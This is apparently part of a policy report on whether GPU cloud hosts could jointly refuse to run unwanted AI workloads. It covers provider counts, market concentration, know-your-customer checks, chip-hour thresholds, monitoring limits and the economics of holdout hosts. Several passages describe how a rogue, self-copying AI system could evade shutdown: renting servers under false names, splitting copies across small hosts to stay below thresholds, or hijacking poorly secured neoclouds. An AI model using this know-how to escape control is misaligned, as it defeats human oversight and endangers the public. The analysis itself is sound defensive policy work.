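*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 169 in March of that year and 124 in October 2024. Some of the increase may come from better searching. Much of the gap between 209 and viabandwidth's 588 entries probably comes from general-purpose clouds, which rent out GPUs alongside ordinary servers and make up 201 of those entries. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* rated 84 providers and put its coverage at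 95% of the market by volume. If the 95% refers to the rated firms, the other 125 share 5% of the market, an average of 0.04% each.

Not all these companies could run a large model. In viabandwidth's directory, 339 advertise the H100 and 191 its faster successor, the B200, but only 87 advertise the GB200, which Nvidia sells in racks of up to 72 linked chips. Some advertisers may own only a handful of chips or resell someone else's, so 339 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how many hosts could run a model with 670 billion weights. If each host independently has a 1% chance of wrongly agreeing to run a model, the chance that all of them refuse is 3% with 339 hosts and 21% with 157.

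### Host countries

Every country with AI computing on its soil adds a government that could order the hosts there to refuse to run an AI system. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked the websites of six cloud providers in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They counted 187 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres that customers choose by location) in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs.

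Seventeen of the 30 countries had chips recent enough for developing large models. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call these countries the Compute North, and all of them except China and India are rich. The other 13, the Compute South, had only a type of chip from 2017 that is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. The rest of the world, the Compute Desert, had no GPUs from these six cloud providers.

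The three researchers later extended the census to nine clouds with about 70% of the world market, according to the abstract, which a Chinese website reposted as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 could support training, up from 17 in 2023, though some of the increase may come from the three extra clouds.

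Both censuses count places but not the chips in each. In 2023 China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States 22, but the ownership figures are less even. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said some regions have so few GPUs that only a handful of customers can use them at once. The 2023 census also excluded Google's own AI chips and all smaller hosts, so a country in the Compute Desert may still have some AI computing. viabandwidth's directory, which includes small firms, covers 48 countries.

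*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider search, which found 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The dataset ends in the third quarter of 2024 and includes planned projects and many that are not for AI. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of value was 56%. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operators for 36% of the value, and they warn that they probably missed much of China's building.

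### Names and independent decisions

A host that resells another firm's machines under its own name is not a separate place for a workload to run. Nanos and colleagues looked up who owned the internet addresses of the servers they tested, and for many smaller providers the owner was Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. Large firms also resell. Microsoft, for example, rents machines from neoclouds and rents them on to its own customers.

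When a reseller rents out another firm's machines, either the reseller or the owner can stop a customer's workload. If each wrongly accepts 5% of unwanted customers and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% get past both. The weakest-link rule applies between hosts, but in a chain of resale one careful firm is enough to stop a workload. The second check helps only if the owner examines the reseller's customers individually. An owner that knows only the reseller has to accept or refuse all of its customers together, including the harmless ones.

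Other names cover more than one decision-maker. A directory lists a marketplace as a single company, but its machines belong to many independent owners. viabandwidth lists 30 distributed networks, which pool GPUs across many locations, and one such network may have more owners than all the neoclouds combined. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, the newer of xAI's two Memphis data centres. If the contract gives them a say over customers, that site has more than one gatekeeper. An investor with stakes in several hosts could also press the same policy on all of them.

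National law can bind many hosts at once. Richardson and colleagues start from an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity stands in the United States, and add the American operators' 48% share of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

One government might therefore have a legal claim on about 76% of the world's capacity. This figure uses a project's value as a measure of its computing and counts projects without a known operator as not American. If American firms had the same share of those projects as of projects with known operators, about 75%, the total would be nearly 90%. Epoch's ownership data give a similar figure, with the five American hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owning about 78% of AI computing. But Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control, which also depends on the company's cooperation and on the government of the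 country where the machines are.

New national projects add computing providers faster than they add independent ones. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI surveyed the "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments worried about depending on foreign firms. These products can give a country more control over its data and machines, but they often change how it depends on foreign firms without ending that dependence. If a national cloud runs on an American firm's platform, the government can refuse a workload, but the American firm may be able to refuse it too.

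### Concentration and unanimity

Economists have a standard measure of how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Its inverse is the "effective" number of firms, meaning the number of equally large firms that would give the same index. Take an invented market for AI computing in which four firms hold 30%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and twenty small firms hold 1% each. The index is

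0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.187

and 1/0.187 is about 5.3. By this measure the market behaves as if it had about five firms. But to keep an unwanted workload off every machine, all twenty-four must refuse.

The next table shows that the gap between the two numbers grows as the small firms split up. In each row, the four large firms keep their shares and the small ones divide the remaining 20% equally.

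| Small firms | Effective number of firms | Refusals needed for unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 firm with 20% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 20 firms with 1% each | 5.3 | 24 |
| 200 firms with 0.1% each | 5.4 | 204 |

Squaring the shares makes small ones count for almost nothing, so a competition authority would see almost no difference between the second and third rows. But if each firm mistakenly fails to refuse 1% of the time, all of them refuse in 79% of cases in the second row and 13% in the third.

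The index is still useful when the aim is only to limit how much computing an unwanted system gets. If the four large firms refuse, the system loses 80% of the market in every row, and persuading the twentieth small firm removes only one more percentage point. The actual market looks more like the third row, because real small hosts are much smaller than those in the second. One percent of the world's AI computing would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, over a third of what xAI owned.

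### What the small hosts could carry

Suppose the ten largest owners of AI chips all refuse to run a workload. Seven of them are probably the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, and owners other than these seven hold 4.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures do not identify the other three. If each of the three were as large as xAI, which is a generous assumption, owners outside the top ten would still hold about 2.75 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world's total.

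At nine H100s per copy, the remaining chips could hold about 300,000 copies of a system with 670 billion weights. This figure is rough because H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory. It is also far too high as a forecast because most of these chips are already in use. To check its figures for CoreWeave's revenue, Epoch assumed that customers use 80% of the chips at any time. If a fifth of the remaining chips were idle and their owners were all willing to rent them out, the idle chips could hold about 61,000 copies. Nanos and colleagues met some providers that had sold out completely and had no plans to expand, so even if willing, they could not host a new system until a customer left.

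The next table compares the computing that several workloads need with the 2.75 million H100-equivalents. Developers of the strongest closed models seldom publish the models' sizes, so the first three rows again assume 670 billion weights.

| Workload | H100-equivalents | Share of what the ten largest leave |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | 9 | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 copies | 9,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 copies | 90,000 | 3% |
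| A training run on the scale of GPT-4 | 10,000 to 40,000 | 0.4% to 1.5% |
| A large site built for one developer (Abilene, September 2025) | 250,000 | 9% |
| Serving about a billion users, as OpenAI did in 2025 | about 870,000 | 32% |

The range for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is based on Epoch's remark that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4 training runs at once. The data centre that Oracle built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had grown to about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. The figure in the last row is half of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used in December 2025, because the company split its computing about equally between serving users and research.

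The first three rows differ from a training run in how the chips must be arranged. Each copy of a finished model works separately, so a customer can place a hundred copies with one host and fifty with another. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results many times a minute, which requires fast connections and months of reliable operation. Small hosts often struggle with this. Some of the providers that Nanos and colleagues tested had first installed Slurm, the standard software for sharing out large jobs among machines, only about a week before the test. Developers can train across distant sites, but the slow links between them make it harder. Chips spread over a hundred small hosts can therefore run many copies of a model but are poorly suited to a large training run.

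Developing a new frontier model takes more computing than the final training run. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments, and a group that had to repeat that work would need far more chips than for the final run alone. A group that downloads published weights or steals weights skips training altogether, as does an AI system that copies itself. The first three rows are the relevant ones for these cases.

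In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, judged that AI systems outside anyone's control might obtain enough computing to grow into a large population, though its researchers disagreed about how seriously to take the threat. The stock of chips has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's own computing, for example, quadrupled in 2025. A population that would have strained the rental market in 2024 would take up a smaller share of it now.

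Money may also limit an unwanted system more than the supply of chips does. At $2 an hour for an H100, the price Epoch assumes in its check on CoreWeave, running one copy continuously costs about $158,000 a year, a hundred copies about $16 million, and a thousand about $158 million. One copy can work on many requests at once, so a thousand copies could do the work of many more than a thousand people, and a successful fraud might pay for them. Still, an unwanted system that fills its first holdout's capacity has to find both another holdout and the money to pay it.

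A single small holdout is therefore enough for some purposes. A host with ten H100s can keep one copy running, and that copy can look for other hosts. A host with 1,000 can run 111 copies, enough for a serious campaign of fraud or intrusion. If 500 small owners equally shared the 3.3 million H100-equivalents in the last row of the ownership table, each could run more than 700 copies, though most probably own less than that average. If one copy can do the harm, even the smallest host on viabandwidth's list with a suitable server would be enough.

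Training a model on the scale of GPT-4 requires a host with tens of thousands of well-connected chips. Several neoclouds and national projects could provide that, but a typical reseller could not. If training a new frontier model or serving hundreds of millions of people takes several hundred thousand chips, refusal by perhaps a dozen owners would largely prevent it. But hosts are growing quickly. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2023, and two years later CoreWeave owned eight times as many. If this growth continues, within a few years smaller hosts will be able to handle training runs that only the largest can handle now.

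## How a host recognises and refuses a workload

A host can refuse only the customers it recognises as unwanted, so how often it wrongly accepts one (the error rate e) depends on what it can find out about them. Hosts usually know who is paying and how many chips are running, but they know much less about what the chips are doing.

### Four roles for a host

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives hosts four roles in supervising AI. As a securer, a host protects its buildings, machines and network so that nobody steals a customer's model. As a record keeper, it stores information about its customers and how they use its machines. As a verifier, it checks whether those records are true, for example by confirming that a customer's company exists. As an enforcer, it slows, limits or cuts off customers who break the law or its terms of service. Airlines already do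 similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board.

Heim and colleagues wanted hosts to help regulators supervise the few companies that build the most capable models, which is a narrower aim than keeping out every unwanted workload. A host that wants to turn away a ransomware gang needs the same four abilities, but it has to use them on a smaller customer who looks much like the host's other customers.

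### From sign-up to the first machine

When a customer opens an account, hosts commonly collect a name, an email address, card details and the internet address the customer connects from, but customers can falsify much of this. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the host also verifies who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the machines for. Banks have long used such checks to find money launderers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that hosts ask for proof of company registration, the directors' names, the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, and a general statement of purpose. The host would then compare the answers with government registers and sanctions lists.

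Egan and Heim add that the customer could be an AI system trying to copy itself, so a host should verify that it is dealing with a real person or company. An agent that ignores a shutdown order and rents servers under a false name would face this check only at hosts that carry it out. Even after confirming that a company is genuine and that its owners are not on any list, a host may still not know what the company will do with the machines.

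Payment ties the account to a card or bank account, and so to a name that a bank has probably checked. Egan and Heim would treat an unclear source of funds as a warning sign, and a customer who could not explain it might lose access. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. A criminal group with plenty of money would pass that check.

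Because the host sets up the machines, it knows exactly which chips a customer has, how many there are and how fast the connections between them are. An order for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network probably means a large training run, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the host ask such a customer to declare its purpose. An order for nine chips could come from a university, a software company or a fraudster.

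### What a host learns while the job runs

Once the job is running, the host records how long each chip is in use, because it bills by the hour. Many hosts also measure power draw and the traffic between machines to find faults. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial hosts, large and small, and found that hosts often use such measurements to understand their customers' workloads. Hosts do not normally look at the customer's code or data. Their contracts forbid it except in special cases, and some hosts sell "confidential computing", which seals off part of the hardware so that the host can't look in.

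A host can use these measurements to estimate how much computing a customer has used and roughly what kind of work it is doing. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, across ten types of model. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, so real customers would probably be harder to classify. No one has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to control AI through its hardware.

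Software that is 95% accurate can also produce mostly false alarms when unwanted workloads are rare. Suppose 10,000 workloads are running, ten of them are unwanted, and the software misjudges 5% of each kind. It raises an alarm for nine or ten of the unwanted workloads and for about 500 harmless ones, so 98% of the alarms are false. A host that cut off every flagged customer would do mostly harm, which is the danger Lo and Zhao's model describes. Staff would have to follow up each alarm, and a small host may have nobody to do it.

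Even with better software, a host would struggle to tell harmful workloads from harmless ones, because a copy of a model that writes ransomware does the same kind of arithmetic as a copy that answers a shop's email. Heim and colleagues think a host can probably recognise the large-scale running of models, but can't currently tell which model is running or what for, unless it looks at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing might one day help, since the sealed hardware could confirm which program it is running without exposing the data. The host would then know which model a willing customer is running, but not what the model's output is for.

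### Complaints, suspension and warnings to other hosts

The victim of a harmful workload is often the first to learn of it. A hospital under attack may trace the attack to an internet address and write to the host that owns it. If the host has kept its records, it can look up which customer was using that address at the time. It can't tell from the complaint alone whether the complaint is true, or whether someone broke into the customer's account. Complaints also depend on somebody noticing the harm, so nobody has a reason to complain about a group that trains a dangerous model in private until the group uses the model.

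Closing the account is the easiest step because the host controls the machines, and Heim and colleagues rate it as highly feasible. A host can also reduce the number of chips a customer can use, or pause a job while it asks questions, much as a bank holds a suspicious transfer. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over export controls, because a host can end remote access at any time, while a government can't recall a chip that has gone abroad.

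But closing an account doesn't block the model. The customer still has the file of weights, and Heim and colleagues write that hosts can't yet refuse a particular model wherever it turns up, again because they would have to look at code or data.

The host can then warn other hosts. Hosts already exchange some information with other companies to prevent fraud, but American competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what hosts may share. They are encouraged by an earlier statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce American competition law, that a well-designed exchange of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Hosts could also use a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two firms find the names that appear on both their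 lists without revealing the rest. A host that receives a warning knows only what the sender put in it, so wrongly listed customers need a way to appeal.

### Counting chip-hours

Thorough checks on every customer would be expensive, so Egan and Heim propose requiring them only for customers who use a great deal of computing. Hosts bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into an approximate number of operations. The threshold would start near the amount of computing used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and the government would revise it regularly. A host would set alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the identity check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold and the developers of leading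 models use far more.

One possible threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach this level, or about 130 million chip-hours. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, or 13 million chip-hours by the same conversion. The table applies both figures to a customer who keeps all its work with one host. Each copy is again of a system with 670 billion weights and runs on nine H100s.

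| Use | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 60,000 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 1,000 copies | 9,000 | 60 days | 20 months |
| 100 copies | 900 | 20 months | 16 years |
| 1 copy | 9 | 164 years | 1,640 years |

The training run crosses both thresholds before it ends. A criminal group running a hundred copies of a model could extort money for more than a year and a half before even the lower threshold led to an identity check. Egan and Heim did not intend to catch such a group. Their proposal leaves out the running of finished models, and they accept that people can do harm with models that need little computing.

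Ansari's later taxonomy, *Beyond Training* (September 2026), explains why know-your-customer (KYC) checks for training do not carry over easily to running models. KYC for training deals with a few identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Running models involves a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Many small deployments can together use as much computing as one large deployment while each stays too small to attract attention. Developers can also make a modest model more capable by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times, which adds nothing to the training total. Ansari found that neither the European nor the American threshold places any duty on running models.

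*Beyond Training* lists twenty ways to govern AI systems while they run, such as metering each request, tracing it to an account, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and suspending the customer. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one large company already uses the basic technology commercially. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, in services where the company runs the model and can examine every request a customer sends. A host that rents out bare machines doesn't handle these requests, so many of the fifteen tools are of no use to it.

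The ratings also depend on who the adversary is. Thirteen of the twenty tools are rated adequate against a user with few resources, and three against a user with a state's resources. None is rated adequate against a state that runs the service on its own machines. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgements, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

### Customers with several hosts

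A host's records cover only its own customers. Ansari's hardware survey rates billing data as the monitoring tool most ready for use, but notes that nobody combines data from different hosts and that the data leave out machines that firms own privately. A customer refused by one host can split its use among other hosts or countries. For this reason, the survey finds know-your-customer (KYC) checks simple enough for a single host, but coordination between hosts difficult.

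How much this matters depends again on the workload. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much training computing as the last. If the threshold lies just above the present generation, a developer training the next one would need more than ten hosts to stay below it at each, every host with a very large cluster, and would have to coordinate them over slow connections. Few developers could do that unnoticed. Copies of a finished model do not need to exchange results, so a developer could spread them across hosts without facing this obstacle.

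Hosts could add up their records only if they knew which accounts at different hosts belonged to the same customer. This makes the chip-hour proposal circular, because the thorough identity check begins only after a customer crosses the threshold, but hosts need to know the customer's identity to notice that its total use has crossed it. Egan and Heim mention a possible solution, a light check for every customer and a full one for the largest. Every customer would then have to undergo a check good enough to match accounts across hosts.

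### Customers the host never meets

When computing is sold through a reseller, the owner of the machines sees one account, one bill and one block of chips, and may never learn who the users are. Even a thorough and correct KYC check on the reseller can leave the owner knowing nothing about them. Usage records mix the work of all the reseller's customers. Chip-hour counts are misleading too, since a reseller with a thousand tiny customers may cross a threshold that none of them comes near, while a large customer who buys from several resellers may never appear as a large customer. If a victim complains, the owner can only ask the reseller who was responsible, and may get no answer.

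Egan and Heim's checklist would have the host look into the firms to which its customer resells computing. In 2024 the United States Commerce Department proposed that foreign resellers of American hosts should identify their customers, and the United States rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips also includes due diligence on customers. Such duties move the check to the firm that deals directly with the customer, but the host still has to trust the result. A host could protect itself better with a contract that requires the reseller to record who used which machine and to stop a single customer's job on request. A small reseller may find that costly, and a host that insists on it may lose the reseller's business to one that doesn't.

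### The case against checking everyone

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, published a case against broad know-your-customer (KYC) duties in AI. It argues that such duties make sense only if a particular kind of transaction carries a high risk of crime, milder remedies have failed, the check can pick out the dangerous cases, and the authorities then act on them. Cato doubts that most uses of AI meet these conditions. In one of its examples, two people give an AI system the same request to map the exposed parts of a hospital's network. One is testing the hospital's defences on its behalf and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. Cato argues that asking them what they are doing would "filter for candor, more so than criminality", because the criminal would lie.

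Cato's evidence on cost comes from banking. It reports that in one year the American rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports on customers, but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because it covers only one agency's investigations and leaves out any money launderers whom the checks deterred. It still shows how a duty to report can make the useful reports hard to find.

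The privacy objection is that if AI companies had to keep descriptions of their customers' security work, a thief or a corrupt employee could learn which firms had unrepaired weaknesses. Cato also expects that researchers and journalists who study attacks to prevent them would stop asking questions, or would switch to foreign or downloadable models that no American company can observe. The costs would fall disproportionately on small firms, which would protect large ones from competition.

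Some of these arguments apply differently to hosts. Cato's argument concerns an AI company that receives and stores its customers' requests. A host that rents out machines holds identity documents and statements of purpose, which are sensitive but do not reveal everyone's weaknesses. However, a host would find it even harder than an AI company to tell the tester from the gang, because it never sees the requests. A complaint could help the host tell them apart, since the hospital that hired the tester has no reason to complain, but it would come only after the attack had begun.

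Defenders of KYC can reply that the checks need not be broad. Cato accepts them when a company gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Egan and Heim would check only a small number of very large customers, so a journalist or a university group would fall far below the threshold. Heim and colleagues add that privacy law generally protects individuals more strictly than companies.

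A narrower check, however, misses more running copies. Hosts could catch more of them by counting how many chips a customer uses at once, which Heim and colleagues already want hosts to estimate alongside the total. If the full check began at 500 H100s, it would apply to the group with a hundred copies on the first day. A customer who rents 500 H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour pays about $8.8 million, so proving its identity would cost little by comparison. But any threshold low enough to cover a single copy on nine chips would also cover a great many harmless firms and laboratories. Where one copy is enough to do the damage, hosts would have to check nearly everybody, and Cato's objections would then apply in full.

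### Control of one's own machines

Every step so far assumes that the host decides who uses its machines, but an intruder does not open an account, pay or state a purpose. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that "neoclouds have limited cybersecurity" and that the next agents to go rogue would "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". In its report on his remarks, Asianet Newsable noted that CoreWeave describes security as part of its whole cloud and that Nebius, another neocloud, has brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. Both are among the best-known neoclouds, so their precautions are weak evidence of how well the hundreds of smaller hosts are protected.

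Sutskever's warning is a prediction, but the break-in at Hugging Face makes it hard to dismiss. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that the usual precautions of a security-conscious host, combined with careful customers, would stop most opportunistic attackers but not experts such as state-backed hackers. When an AI system steals computing, Harris's f rises even though nobody granted the system any. Heim and colleagues suggest stricter security standards for hosts whose machines could train the most advanced models, but a host with 1,000 chips would be too small to be covered.

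## What providers and governments gain by serving refused customers

A host may recognise an unwanted workload and run it anyway for the money. A customer that most hosts have refused has few alternatives, so a host still willing to serve it can charge it more than other customers. If the reward for serving such customers grows with every host that refuses, the last refusals will be the hardest to obtain.

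### The last holdout's price

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010; journal version 2012) works out this effect for countries that hide foreigners' money. It examines the OECD's campaign to persuade these countries, one after another, to share information with foreign tax offices.

In their model, a government taxes its residents' capital at a rate r, the highest it can set, and two havens offer to hide the money for a fee. Some residents never move their money. A share h₁ of the capital will go only to the first haven, a share h₂ only to the second, and a share m to whichever is cheaper. If the first haven has at least as much loyal capital as the second, the havens can expect to earn

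- first haven: h₁r
- second haven: (h₂ + m) · h₁r / (h₁ + m)

If one haven closes, the other has no competitor to undercut, so it charges the full price r and earns (h + m)r, where h is its own loyal share.

The same reasoning applies to two hosts, A and B, that still serve customers everyone else refuses. Suppose these customers want 1,000 H100s running all year and would pay up to $5 per chip-hour, compared with an ordinary price of $2. Customers for 250 of the chips will deal only with A, customers for another 250 will deal only with B, and the rest choose the cheaper host. Each host could charge $5 and serve only its loyal customers, earning $6.6 million a year more than it would from them at the ordinary price. Competition for the other customers lowers prices until neither host can expect a larger gain than this. If A starts to refuse, its loyal customers go unserved, and B rents out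 750 chips at $5. The second row of the table shows what happens if no customer is loyal.

| Customers | Each host's extra earnings while both serve | Extra earnings of the last holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Half are loyal to one host | $6.6 million | $19.7 million |
| All choose the cheaper host | $0 | $26.3 million |

In the first row, a threatened loss of $10 million a year would make one host refuse, but the other would then gain $19.7 million by staying. Paying the hosts to refuse has the same difficulty. If they negotiate one at a time, A wants $6.6 million and B then wants $19.7 million. A joint offer, which pays only if both accept, costs $13.1 million in total because neither host can hope to be the last one left. Elsayyad and Konrad find that in their model a joint offer is worth the government's money but separate offers never are. A joint offer can still fail if each haven expects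 the other to reject it, since its own answer then makes no difference. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest adding a very small payment for a haven that accepts when the other does not.

If tax havens must close one at a time, it is cheapest to start with the one that has the most loyal customers. The OECD's recent agreements had mostly been with smaller havens, and Elsayyad and Konrad warn that such early successes make the remaining cases look easier than they will be.

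One of their results does not carry over to computing. Closing a single tax haven leaves the government worse off than closing none, because its own residents pay the higher fees at the remaining havens. When a holdout provider charges a ransomware gang more, the provider profits, and the gang's victims benefit too because the gang can run fewer copies. A budget of $16 million runs a hundred copies for a year at $2 an hour, but only forty at $5.

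The model also assumes a fixed number of havens, but a new host can open wherever somebody has chips. A markup of $3 an hour would attract competitors, who would bring the price back down. The last holdout's large reward would then be temporary, but each newcomer would be another host to persuade.

### What a host puts at risk

A host must weigh the extra income against lawsuits, sanctions, and the loss of suppliers and respectable customers. The balance depends heavily on the kind of host and on whether it has idle chips. A host with a waiting list gains only the markup a refused customer pays, since someone else would rent the chips at the ordinary price. A host with idle chips gains almost the whole payment. Renting out 900 idle H100s at $2 an hour each brings in $15.8 million a year, while the electricity for the chips costs about $0.5 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

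The value of that $15 million depends on the host, as some invented figures illustrate. A hyperscaler with $100 billion a year in cloud sales would lose $1 billion if a scandal drove away 1% of its business, so it should refuse the customer unless the chance of such a scandal is below about 1.5%. A neocloud that rents most of its chips to a few AI companies might lose a tenant worth $150 million a year, so it should refuse unless the chance of that is below 10%. A small firm with 1,000 chips, 900 of them idle, has only $1.75 million in other sales. Losing all of them would cost it far less than the refused customer pays, so only something worse, such as prison or the seizure of its machines, could deter it.

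A neocloud owes interest on its chips whether or not anyone rents them, and the chips lose value as faster ones appear, so when demand falls, it is tempted to accept any paying customer, including one that other providers have refused. But a lender may call in its loan if the neocloud comes under sanctions, and a large tenant such as Microsoft can press it to turn the customer away. A neocloud that has already lost its main tenant is more worrying, because it has idle chips and no longer faces that tenant's pressure.

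Dependence on others can restrain even a host that doesn't care about the harm. But a state-owned cloud may not need to make a profit, and losing tenants won't bankrupt it if the treasury covers its losses, so its conduct depends mainly on what its government wants.

### Governments as holdouts

The havens in Elsayyad and Konrad's model are countries, so the argument about rewards applies to governments with little change. A government that lets its hosts serve refused customers may gain investment, taxes and electricity sales, as well as chips on its own soil that it could use in an emergency. A new national data centre can be hard to fill with domestic customers, and foreign ones help pay for it.

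If the United States and a few American hosts draw up the list of customers to refuse, some governments buying "sovereign" computing may see the list as the kind of dependence they are trying to escape. They could agree that a workload is dangerous and still object to letting Washington decide. Fair procedures and a say in who goes on the list might win over such a government at a lower cost than payments.

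Rivalry gives a government another motive to serve refused customers, since harm done abroad may not hurt it. Bruce (2025), in *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*, a statement for the US State Department, accused Russia of offering "safe harbor" to cybercriminals who attack the United States and its allies. But Russian police have arrested two leaders of Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company, for serving BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. The authorities may tolerate a host until its customers do harm at home. If so, a government would have less reason to shelter an AI system that copies itself and ignores orders than to shelter a gang that attacks only foreigners. This supports Boudry's point about hostile states,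 but it gives no reassurance about an AI system that obeys such a state.

A country can also become a refuge without wanting to. Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers* attributes the difficulty of closing criminal hosts in the Netherlands, a rich country with capable police, to weak laws. The investigation that led to the Zservers raid took more than a year. Governments can also be slow to reach agreements with each other. According to Elsayyad and Konrad, OECD countries and financial centres signed only 100 agreements on exchanging tax information between 2000 and the London summit of 2009.

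### A holdout's own accounts

Some hosting companies already make a business of serving customers whom others refuse. People call them "bulletproof" hosts because they ignore complaints and help customers stay online despite attempts to shut them down. Their customers include ransomware gangs, sellers of counterfeit medicine and people who run networks of hijacked computers.

*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) studied one of them, MaxiDed, using the company's own records. Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed in May 2018 and arrested its alleged owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators rebuilt its database, and the researchers analysed more than seven years of orders, prices and payments. To check whether MaxiDed had falsified its records, the researchers compared them with data from a police wiretap lasting over two years, archived copies of the company's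 web shop, and its suppliers' advertised prices. The records matched well, though 2.9% of server orders referred to offers missing from the database.

MaxiDed owned no network. Fourteen outside merchants offered servers on its site, and MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Most of the merchants rented the servers from ordinary hosts without any special agreement. For each server, the merchant ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse it allowed, such as sending spam or scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. The servers came from 394 hosts, most of which probably did not know what the servers were for. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the host cut them off, so they bore most of the risk.

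Noroozian and colleagues found modest prices, though earlier reports had led them to expect high ones. The median price of a virtual server, which is a share of a machine, was $35 a month if it allowed abuse and $25 if it did not, a markup of 40%. For a whole machine, the prices were $146 and $95, a markup of 54%. The merchant and MaxiDed had to share these markups. The riskiest category, servers that let customers fake the origin of their traffic, had a median price of $174, about 3.5 times the median for servers that allowed no abuse. Part of that difference may come from better hardware, because the comparison mixes virtual and whole machines.

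The profits were even smaller. The table compares them with the profits of DepFile, a file-sharing service that MaxiDed's administrators ran on servers rented through their own site. DepFile became a major channel for child sexual abuse material.

| Year | MaxiDed revenue | MaxiDed profit | DepFile profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $458,000 | $278,000 | $86,000 |
| 2014 | $420,000 | $91,000 | $934,000 |
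| 2015 | $615,000 | $44,000 | $809,000 |
| 2016 | $733,000 | $7,000 | $965,000 |
| 2017 | $566,000 | −$306,000 | $1,157,000 |
| 2018 (to May) | $178,000 | −$185,000 | $417,000 |

From 2011 to 2018, MaxiDed took in $3.4 million and kept about $280,000, from which it still had to pay for staff and offices. DepFile never paid about $400,000 it owed MaxiDed. With that money, MaxiDed's profit would have been about $680,000 before those expenses, or less than $100,000 a year.

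Noroozian and colleagues attribute most merchants' low profits to oversupply. Customers only ever bought about 20% of the 14,931 offers that allowed abuse. The merchants sold nearly identical servers and competed on price. Elsayyad and Konrad's model predicts low profits when many sellers compete for customers with no loyalty to any of them. MaxiDed was far from the last holdout, because its merchants could always rent from another unsuspecting host. The study therefore weakens the idea that refused customers always pay high prices, but it can't show what they would pay if only one host remained. It also covers only one company, which the police caught, and a host that avoids capture for longer may earn more.

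A business like MaxiDed's that dealt in AI chips would have a similar number of potential suppliers, since up to 339 companies advertise the H100. But nine H100s at $2 an hour each cost about $13,000 a month, compared with $146 for MaxiDed's typical machine. A host would have more reason to check a stranger who orders at that price, and a merchant would lose more if the customer's payment turned out to be stolen. With fewer willing sellers and more expensive servers, markups might be larger than MaxiDed's.

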